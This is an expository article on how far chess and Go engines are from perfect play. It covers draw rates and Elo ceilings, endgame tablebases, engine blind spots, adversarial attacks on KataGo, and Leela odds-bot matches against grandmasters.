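Suppose that a share d of the games between two players are drawn and the stronger player wins all the rest. The stronger player's expected score is then 1 − d/2, and the Elo formula gives a rating lead of

D = 400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

No player can have a larger lead at that draw rate.

| Share of games drawn | Stronger player's expected score | Largest possible rating lead |
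| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | 0.89 | 363 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 241 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 147 |
| 73% | 0.635 | 96 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 35 |
| 98% | 0.51 | 7 |

If 98% of games are drawn, the stronger player can score at most 51%, a lead of about 7 Elo points, however much better its moves are. It can extend that lead only by getting its opponent to make losing mistakes more often.

Draws can hide a lot of progress. Suppose engine A makes a losing mistake in 1% of its games against engine B, and B makes one in 2%. If we ignore games in which both go wrong, A scores 50.5% and leads by 3.5 Elo points. Now suppose A's programmers make its losing mistakes a hundred times rarer. Its ratio of wins to losses rises from 2 to 1 to 200 to 1, but its lead rises to only 6.9 points. The change would barely show on a rating list, and testers would need many thousands of games to detect it.

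### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

One remedy is to start games from positions that already favour one side. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, argued in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that openings on the border between a win and a draw should let even slightly better play affect the score. Nearly every game is still a draw if the advantage is too small, and the favoured side nearly always wins if it is too large, but in between the result depends on how well the engines play.

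Such openings are unfair in a single game, so testers score them in pairs, with the engines swapping colours for the second game. Suppose White has a winning advantage that is hard to convert. Two equally good engines will tend to get the same result with White, so the pair ends 1–1. A better engine may win with White and draw with Black, winning the pair 1.5–0.5. The Top Chess Engine Championship also uses unbalanced openings to avoid a long series of draws.

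*Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (Schröder, February 2026) reports a match of 3,000 games between Stockfish 18 and Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish won 422, lost 382 and drew 2,196 (73%). White won 731 games and Black only 73, which suggests that the openings favoured White. The colour an engine played affected its score far more than which engine it was. White's overall score of 61% is equivalent to a lead of 77 rating points, whereas Stockfish's 50.7% is equivalent to a lead of about 5.

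A margin of 40 wins could also be luck, since two equal engines would differ by at least that much in roughly one match in six. Andreas Matthies, who wrote the engine RubiChess, considered the hardware unfair to Stockfish, which apparently ran on one core of an ordinary processor while Leela had a powerful graphics card. Schröder replied that nobody would agree on a fair set-up.

Unbalanced openings make progress visible but change what the tests measure. In the Stockfish developers' tests of version 14, doubling the time added more than three times as many points with unbalanced openings as with ordinary ones. The gain with unbalanced openings is the better guide to how much the engine's play improved, though the gain with ordinary openings better reflects its results in normal chess. According to the Lichess poster, new versions of Stockfish defeat old ones only because the openings are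 deliberately biased, and the developers stopped using balanced openings for their regular progress tests in June 2023 because too few games had a winner.

Correspondence players are also looking for remedies for frequent draws. Nickel proposed in 2015 to give a player three quarters of a point for stalemating the opponent. In November 2025 he started a 78-game tournament to test Venceslav Rutar's scoring system as a tiebreaker. A win earns five points, and a draw is split 3–1 in favor of the side with more material, or 2–2 if material is equal. One reader of Nickel's article objected that players would avoid sacrifices and draw even more often. Jef Kaan reported in Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* that the ICCF is also trying unbalanced openings.

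### Ratings without draws

Another remedy is to leave draws out of the calculation. With W wins and L losses, the lead becomes

D = 400 × log10(W / L)

In Blass (2021), *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, calls a rating that ignores draws WILO, for wins and losses. By this measure, Stockfish's lead over Leela in Schröder's match is 17 points instead of 5. Kaufman adds that testers can estimate WILO by using openings near the border between a win and a draw and doubling the ordinary Elo gain.

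Uri Blass gave a natural interpretation of the measure in the same thread. If the players replay draws until somebody wins, the stronger player's chance of winning the contest is W / (W + L). A player that never loses will eventually win even if 98% of games are draws, though this takes 50 games on average. Draws therefore protect the weaker side less when the stronger side can keep trying.

Adam Hair tested Gaviota, a chess engine, against a copy of itself that searched twice as many positions. Over a 64-fold range of search sizes, the gain per doubling fell from 194 points to 124 with draws included, but only from 265 to 245 without them. Most of the apparent slowdown therefore came from draws. Gaviota was much weaker than today's best engines, though, and draws could account for a different share of the slowdown in those engines.

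Leaving out draws can also make engines look further apart than they are in practice. In Schröder's 2021 list, which excluded draws, Stockfish 12 was 286 points ahead of Stockfish 11, compared with at most 168 on lists that count them. Stockfish 13 was rated 4,098, but that rating is based on only 46 losses in 1,203 decisive games and has an error of about 50 points. By this method, an engine that won two games, drew 998 and lost none would have an infinite lead, even though its opponent almost always drew.

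### Is there a highest possible rating?

If chess is a draw, ratings should level off as players stop making losing mistakes. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, put the limit at around 4,000. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026), he argues that an engine at about that level can get at least a draw in any game, so an opponent of similar strength cannot beat it.

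The argument supports the existence of a rating ceiling, but not a specific value for it. Much of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT, and the article's rating curve levels off at 4,000 because Friedel asked for a curve that levels off there.

A reader of Friedel's article, jbuczyna, recalls chess forum discussions from around 2010 about how fast the share of draws rose with ratings and thinking time. By extending that trend, jbuczyna originally estimated that a perfect player would be rated about 3,800, but now thinks 3,700 might be closer. Kai Laskos once expected Komodo to reach a limit in the same range.

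Since then, engines have passed these figures on some lists but not on others. Stockfish 18 is rated 3,806 on Schröder's list, above both of jbuczyna's estimates, and Leela is rated slightly higher. On another prominent list, Stockfish is rated about 3,650, below both estimates. An estimate like 3,800 is therefore meaningless unless the list is specified. Stockfish 13 had already exceeded even Friedel's 4,000 on the 2021 list that ignores draws.

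A more useful question is how often a perfect player would beat today's Stockfish. The formula for the largest possible lead converts each estimate into an answer. On the list where Stockfish is at 3,650, a perfect player would be at

- 3,700 if Stockfish drew about 86% of their games,
- 3,800 if it drew about 59%,
- 4,000 if it drew about 24%.

This assumes that Stockfish wins none of the games and that the perfect player's rating depends only on this match. The correspondence results make 24% look implausibly low for games from the normal starting position, at least when Stockfish has plenty of time. So 4,000 is probably too high a ceiling on that list, and 3,700 could be about right.

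This is a guess, because no perfect player exists to play the match. Correspondence players have days to avoid mistakes, while an engine on a rating list may have only minutes for the whole game. The answer would also depend on whether the perfect player set traps.

### Is chess really a draw?

Steinitz wrote in the nineteenth century that all experts conceded chess is a draw with best play, and the evidence has become much stronger since. If White had a forced win that strong players could find, White's share of wins should rise as play improves. Instead, both sides win less often, and in the latest correspondence finals the only wins came when an opponent died. Experts had also correctly expected checkers and Othello to be draws before anyone proved it.

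Correspondence results don't prove that chess is a draw, because they cover only the lines that players chose. If White had a forced win that took hundreds of precise moves and that no engine could find, correspondence games would still end in draws. Simpler games do have very long wins, such as a checkers position that takes 279 plies to win.

Past confidence has also been misplaced. Edwards recently used modern engines to check his old correspondence games and found serious errors in almost all of them. Today's engines might share errors that only a much stronger engine would reveal.

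In Hex, an extra move never hurts, and a short argument from this fact rules out a forced win for the second player. The argument fails in chess, where some positions are lost only because the player has to move. Nobody has proved that Black doesn't have a forced win, though hardly anyone believes Black has one.

Whether chess is a draw or a win that no existing player can find makes little difference to results between those players, but it would matter a great deal to a player who could find the win.

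### Does strength keep growing in games with few draws?

DeepMind's AlphaZero is useful for comparison because the same method learned chess, shogi and Go, which have very different draw rates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 100 games against a leading program in each. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has few draws because captured pieces can return to the board. In Go, White usually receives compensation that includes half a point, which makes a tie impossible.

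| Game | AlphaZero's opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 402 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 | 70 |

AlphaZero lost no games in chess and eight in shogi, yet its rating lead was four times as large in shogi. Critics objected to the playing conditions for Stockfish, its chess opponent. In a longer match against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. This result gives it a lead of 52 rating points if draws count as half a win, and 565 if they are excluded.

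Go programs' ratings kept rising well after they overtook people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at 3,739. A year later, AlphaGo Zero was at 5,185 on the same scale. It beat AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version rated 4,858, by 89 games to 11. Ratings become less reliable across gaps this large, but the match result shows that there was plenty of room above human play, because both programs were already far stronger than people. These results don't show whether the best Go programs are still improving as quickly.

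Hex has no draws, and in Jones's experiments ratings kept rising until the agents were close to perfect play. So even a game without draws has a ceiling, but in chess, ratings can flatten long before play is perfect.

The absence of draws doesn't guarantee that more computing power helps. In a 2026 forum discussion, Blass suggested that engines would gain more from a doubling of computing power if the rules of chess allowed no draws, but he invented a game without draws in which they would gain nothing. Two engines play 20 chess moves, and White wins if the number of possible 50-ply continuations is even. If working out the winner takes 24 hours, an engine with two hours plays no better than an engine with one.

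### Changing the rules changes the draw rate

Edwards's attempt to win that one game shows how much a draw can depend on the rules. He believed he could force the weakness he needed in his opponent's position, but his opponent could have claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule before the plan worked. Edwards tried another plan, and the game was still drawn.

Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik (2020) tested the effect of rules more systematically in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. They had AlphaZero learn nine variants of chess from scratch, each with a small rule change, and then play many games against itself. In one variant neither side could castle, in another pawns could advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and in a third players could capture their own pieces.

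AlphaZero learned several chess variants by the same method as ordinary chess, but played more decisive games in them. The high draw rate in chess is therefore partly due to its rules, and we can't infer from it that machines in general are running out of room to improve. However, AlphaZero also drew more often in the variants when it had more time to think. The researchers suggest that the variants may also be draws with perfect play, and that some are harder to play well.

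## How far from perfect are the strongest players?

Nobody can count the mistakes in a whole game of chess, because nobody knows the value of most positions. For endings with few pieces, however, a tablebase gives the proven result of every position, so researchers can check which moves by people or engines turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss.

### Building a tablebase

As in checkers, a program works backwards from finished games. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move, then uses the marked positions to work out which others are won or lost. It repeats this until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. The number of repetitions needed to mark a position shows how long the win takes.

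Captures and promotions lead into other tables, so the tables have to be built in a certain order. Lichess' article *Op1* (2026) gives the order for eight pieces, counting kings and pawns. Endings without pawns come first, because they depend only on the seven-piece tables. Endings with one pawn come next, then two, and so on up to six, because each promotion leads to an ending with one pawn fewer. A correct table for rook and three pawns against rook and pawn requires 175 other eight-piece tables. Assuming that pawns always become queens would reduce this to eight, but the table would then be wrong wherever a player has to promote to a lesser piece.

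The seven-piece tables give the result of each of about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions, along with a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate or to the next capture or pawn move. The first public set came out in 2012 and took up about 140 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set in 2018, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. It takes up about 18 terabytes in Syzygy, de Man's file format.

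Eight pieces allow about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions, roughly 90 times as many as seven. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist, has calculated tables for those in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. Promoting another pawn leaves this pair in place, so the calculation never needs an eight-piece position outside the set. Lichess put the tables online with his help. They cover only 1.3% of the legal total but about half of the eight-piece endings that people and engines reach, because a game starts with eight such pairs and at least one often survives.

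The full set is much further away. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that can build any pawnless eight-piece table on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. He had finished two of the 2,520 tables, one of them for the unlikely ending of four knights against two rooks. He estimates that the whole set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doesn't expect anyone to complete it before the end of 2030. He thinks the main obstacle is finding somebody willing to store it.

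### What the tables showed about human play

The longest forced wins grow quickly with the number of pieces:

| Pieces | Longest known win, in moves | Counted to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 115 | checkmate |
| 6 | 262 | checkmate |
| 7 | 549 | checkmate |
| 7 | 517 | checkmate, or first capture or promotion |
| 8, without pawns | 584 | checkmate, or first capture or promotion |

Bourzutschky prefers the second way of counting because a few easy moves at the start can inflate the first. In the 549-move win, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult part begins only then. By his preferred count, adding an eighth piece lengthened the longest win by only 67 moves, although people had speculated about wins of more than 1,000. A tournament player could not use the longest of these wins, since the defender could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule.

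Human endgame theory held up fairly well when checked against tablebases. The five-piece record comes from two knights against a pawn. The composer Troitsky analysed this ending in depth before computers existed, and ChessBase reports that tablebases confirmed much of his work. Players did worse during actual games. Tigran Petrosian drew a won ending against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976, and Michael Adams drew one against Hannes Stefansson in 2023. In 2000, Peter Leko could have beaten Alexander Beliavsky from a position that players would normally expect to be a draw. In a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move.

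Lichess chose these examples because they are interesting, so they don't show how often strong players go wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) systematically checked moves from a large database of human games against tablebases. Amateurs often made mistakes with few pieces left, and even the world's best players had error rates well above zero.

### Engines against the answer key

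Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran the same kind of test on Leela Chess Zero. They used every position in which a wrong move could change the result, from nine types of three-piece and four-piece ending. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the result, so Leela was not penalized for winning slowly.

Leela's neural network, like AlphaZero's, has two main outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The researchers tested a strong network and a weak one that had barely begun training. Each network chose moves either by taking the most probable one or by running a search of 400 simulations, each of which adds about one position to the search tree.

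With search, the strong network made no mistakes in about 54,000 three-piece positions. The table gives the share of mistakes in the 20.6 million four-piece positions, added up from the researchers' counts.

| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak network | 10% | 0.8% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The bottom right figure is 714 mistakes, or one in about 29,000 positions, from a very small search. But that rate is an average over all the test positions, most of which would never come up in a game.

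The mistakes clustered in unusual positions. Queen against rook is nearly always a win for the side with the queen when it is that side's turn, and only 3.4% of the test positions with this material were draws. Without search, the strong network misplayed 2% of those draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. With a search of 1,600 simulations, it misplayed only about 0.001% of the draws.

Search did not always help straight away. In one position, the network alone ranked a drawing queen move slightly above the correct move, but its evaluation was much better after the correct move, so a few simulations were enough to fix the choice. In another, both the network's move ranking and its evaluation favoured a drawing king move, and Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. In a third, the network alone chose the winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with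 a drawing king move because the network overrated the resulting position. Leela returned to the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations. Enough search corrected the mistake in all the cases that Haque and colleagues examined.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added Stockfish 15.1 and a sample of five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. These rates are weak evidence of how either engine plays at its best, because the researchers set both to a rating of 2,850, the highest level on Stockfish's adjustable strength setting. A 400-position search again removed most of the mistakes in the endings where they tried it.

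Stockfish made some mistakes that people rarely make. With queen and rook against a lone pawn, it gave up the win in only 0.26% of won positions, but in 87% of those mistakes White was already attacking the pawn, which human players usually take.

Near-perfect play with four pieces does not carry over to larger endings. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position that Black can win by force, though an engine running at full power evaluates it as only slightly better for Black. Someone who relied on the engine could easily conclude that there was no win.

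### Why perfect endings add so little Elo

Looking up the right answers in endgame tablebases makes engines slightly stronger, as expected if they still misplay some endings, but the benefit has been shrinking. In the Stockfish developers' tests with six-piece tablebases and ten-second games, versions 6 to 11 gained about 15 Elo points, versions 12 to 14 gained between 7 and 11, and version 15 gained 2.7.

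In a test that Jouni Uski posted in Ajedrecista's thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Stockfish played 50,000 games against a copy of itself that used six-piece endgame tablebases. The copy finished 1.26 Elo points ahead, with a margin of error of 1.46. Taken at face value, perfect knowledge of every ending with up to six pieces gained Stockfish an extra half-point about once every 275 games.

Part of the explanation is that Stockfish can already work out most of what the tables contain. When the developers tested a version from around Stockfish 10 with tables of different sizes, four-piece tables added nothing, five-piece tables added 9 points, and six-piece tables added another 11. This fits the finding that an engine plays four-piece endings almost perfectly even with a small search. Another poster in the thread pointed out that Stockfish's neural networks learned partly from tablebase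 data. Uski's test therefore measures the value of looking up the answers during a game, which is less than the full value of knowing them.

Mistakes that decide games tend to come while the board still has too many pieces for any tablebase. Players have usually settled the result by the time seven pieces remain. A poster in the Lichess thread *ELO rating* says that games from balanced openings only ever reach endings that are already dead draws. The seven-piece tables cover fewer than one in 10^25 of all chess positions.

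Eight-piece tables seem unlikely to make a huge difference, given how little the best engines gain from the tables they already have. Another poster in that thread does expect a huge difference, because the two sides can have equal numbers of pieces with eight on the board but not with seven.

### Fortresses and missed checkmates

People can sometimes spot mistakes in positions that have too many pieces for a tablebase. In a fortress, the side with less material has a defensive set-up that the other side cannot break through. The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, which uses chess to make an argument about AI takeover, gives an example. White has extra rooks but cannot get them through Black's defences, and Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. People who have just learned the rules can see that this is a draw. Stockfish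 evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough to the fifty-move rule to find the draw. According to the post, Leela does no better.

One commenter explains why nobody has fixed this error. Fortresses are rare, so the error hardly affects results. The Stockfish project tests every change by its results in games between versions of the engine, and code that recognises fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity.

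An engine can also misjudge a position and still play it correctly. Once the fortress is on the board, the game is a draw, so White loses nothing if Stockfish evaluates it as a win. The error loses half a point only if it affects an earlier decision, for example if Stockfish could force a win but plays into the fortress instead.

Leela has a different weakness. It searches mostly the moves that look promising, so it can neglect a winning move that looks bad at first. *Chess AI* (2021) describes testing it on a puzzle with a forced checkmate that involves a sacrifice. After searching 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate. 92.5% of the search had gone to a promising-looking capture and 7.4% to the first move of the mate. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish 12 in which Leela missed a forced mate in five moves that a conventional engine would find almost instantly.

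### A weak player that beats KataGo

The most serious known blind spot in a superhuman program is in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an "adversary" program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights.

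The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass when ending the game meant losing it. This worked in 99.9% of games, and training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

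More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but it still lost most of the games. Search is measured in visits, which are roughly the positions KataGo considers per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, that figure could be off by about 12 percentage points, but the adversary very probably wins more than half the time.

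Yet the adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. Its score of 97.3% against KataGo would give it an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's. KataGo is far above the professionals, and they are far above the amateurs. No set of ratings can describe all these results, because ratings put all players in a single order from weakest to strongest.

People can carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. Playing normally against KataGo is much harder. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head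 start when he beat it 2–1 in July 2026, as Guancha reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

### How well the defences worked

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The new versions soon defended well against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

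In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, the type of network that language models use. KataGo's networks work outwards from small areas of the board, and its developer had suggested that this was why they misjudged large rings.

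| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more such positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
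| | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work.)

All three defences failed against attackers trained to beat them. They did make attacks harder, and the new attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits rarely won at 4,096. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Nearly all the other attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. People find these variations much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle one could still lose to another.

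The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training evidently stops well short of that.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing transformer layers with the kind KataGo uses cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used positions from the original adversary's games and did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. Tseng's team found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy, so a harder test would use an attacker that can adapt to the network.

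### Strength and perfection are different quantities

A player can get closer to perfect play without getting noticeably stronger. Six-piece tablebases eliminate Stockfish's mistakes in a large class of endings but barely change its results. A player can also be overwhelmingly strong against people and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid, as KataGo does.

How far the best programs are from perfect therefore depends on which positions we test. From the normal starting position, top chess engines may rarely make a losing mistake, as the long run of draws in correspondence chess suggests. KataGo's results against professionals would have suggested something similar about Go, but those opponents were not looking for its worst positions. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang's team knows, nobody exploited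 these weaknesses until the team trained a program to search for them.

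## How large a handicap can better play overcome?

Games with equal material no longer show how far the best engines are ahead of people, so testers give the human odds. They remove pieces from the engine's side until the games are close, and use the size of the handicap to measure the engine's lead.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In a 2023 blog post, *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up before a casual player could beat it. Titotal estimated the player's rating at about 1,100 on the FIDE scale and the engine's at 3,549. The Elo formula gives such a player about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. Stockfish ran at the strongest setting on the chess site Lichess and took a second per move.

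| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 1 loss in 10 games | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 2 wins and 2 losses | about 50% |
| Rook | first win after about 50 games | about 2% |
| Knight | lost every game of a few | 0% |

At queen odds, titotal tried to avoid blunders and to exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the traditional scale, a queen counts as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. After both sides exchange their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has few pieces left to set traps with.

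titotal found it much harder to beat Stockfish with rook odds than with two-bishop odds, although a rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops. The extra rook starts in a corner and usually matters most late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the advantage before the rook came into play.

The 50% figure is very uncertain because titotal describes only four games at two-bishop odds. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate from 7% to 93%. But the difference between queen odds and rook odds is far too large to be due to luck.

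### What is a piece worth in Elo?

Taken literally, the even score at two-bishop odds means that two bishops were worth about 2,450 Elo points to titotal, since that was the rating gap they closed. Games between people suggest much smaller values. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who worked on Komodo, on how large a gap an extra knight makes up for:

| Stronger player | Weaker player who breaks even with an extra knight | Value of the knight |
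| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (a title held by players rated around 2,400), and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight rarely decides the game.

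In an experiment with engines, by contrast, a missing piece lowered the Elo rating of shallow searchers more than that of deep searchers. Hintze, in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, had Stockfish 11 play itself at 20 search depths and with 21 handicaps, from no missing pieces to a missing queen, bishop and knight. Every version played every other 18 times.

Kaufman's account probably fits human players better. Even a shallow Stockfish search seldom leaves a piece to be captured for nothing, but beginners often do. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared an engine set to a rating of 1,500 with people of about that rating on Lichess, and found that the engine was better at converting an advantage into a win, by about 0.08 points per game. Hintze's ratings also needed heavy correction, because the raw figures ran from about −2,500 to 5,000.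 In addition, engines that search deeply draw more often, which makes any advantage look smaller in Elo.

But if Kaufman is right, titotal's results are puzzling. A person rated 2,400 can give a knight to one rated 1,800, so an engine rated above 3,500 should be able to give an 1,100-rated player far more than two bishops. The most likely explanation is that Stockfish is bad at giving odds. It searches for the move that does best against the best replies, but when it is a queen down, every move loses against those replies. The search therefore does little to favor positions that a person would find confusing, or to avoid exchanges. titotal suspected that a human grandmaster might do better than the engine by choosing traps that suit the opponent.

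### Engines built to give odds

Volunteers from the Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) project began building engines for this purpose around the start of 2024. Their first odds bots used ordinary Leela networks with a "contempt" setting, which makes the engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. According to an early Lc0 post, the bots' rapid rating on Lichess was about 2,250 when Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight, and about 1,800 when Leela started without its queen and the opponent had all its pieces.

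Larger handicaps worked poorly. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the networks sometimes seemed to evaluate positions as though their missing bishops were still on the board.

The volunteers then trained new networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another contributor describe the method. The volunteers start with a strong Leela network and generate 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela plays a piece down against a "human-like" network, such as Maia, that has learned to imitate people's moves. The two sides never swap colours, so the new network learns to give odds with one colour and to expect human play from the other. Because the starting network is already strong, this takes far fewer games than the 44 million AlphaZero needed to learn chess from scratch.

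The next improvement was to the search. At first, the odds bots played worse if they searched too much. A longer search finds the refutation of each trap, so Leela abandons the trap even if a person would probably have fallen for it. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed a remedy. On Leela's own turns, the search works as usual. On the opponent's turns, it works as usual only for a fixed number of visits, N. After that, it stops updating its view of which reply is best, and instead picks each reply a at random with probability

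P(a) = N(a) / N

where N(a) is the number of the first N visits that went to that reply. Suppose that N is 40, and that 30 of those visits went to a tempting capture and 10 to the correct defence. From then on, the search assumes that the opponent makes the capture three times in four, even if the capture turns out to be a disaster. Leela can thus look far ahead while still expecting an opponent who doesn't.

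Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Using 25 times more computing power lowered the win rate from 35% to 25% with ordinary search, but raised it from 58% to 82% with the new method. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points against people online. In game theory terms, the bots approximate a best response to human players instead of perfect play.

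The bots also avoid exchanges, for the same reason that titotal sought them. Kaufman (2025) points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4.

### Two years of matches

Engines used to give grandmasters much smaller handicaps. Komodo beat the grandmaster Joel Benjamin by 2.5 to 1.5 in a match that included one game in which Benjamin started with several free moves (Copeland, *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin*). *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches in which it gave grandmasters a knight.

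The table gives the main results of the Leela odds bots. A time control of 3+2 means three minutes per player for the whole game, plus two seconds per move. Leela usually moves within a second or two, even in slow games.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time control | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | mostly 3+2 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
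| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14 points out of 34 | 41% |

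Leela's matches against Navara and Liang allow a fair before-and-after comparison because, as Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes, the two players' ratings were almost identical. Leela used an ordinary network with contempt against Navara, and one of the new networks against Liang nine months later. In the 3+2 games alone, it scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang, a gain of about 430 Elo points. With only six games against Navara and ten against Liang, that figure could be off by around 300 points either way, but even a gain of 130 points would be large for nine months.

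Benjamin, a former US champion, was IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. He played the first knight-odds match against Leela at a slow time control, winning the first two games and drawing the third. The developers then raised Leela's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and Leela scored 3 to 2 over the remaining five games. In Blass's thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman acknowledges that the improvement could be a coincidence. The same thread reports the result against Caruana, then ranked second in the world.

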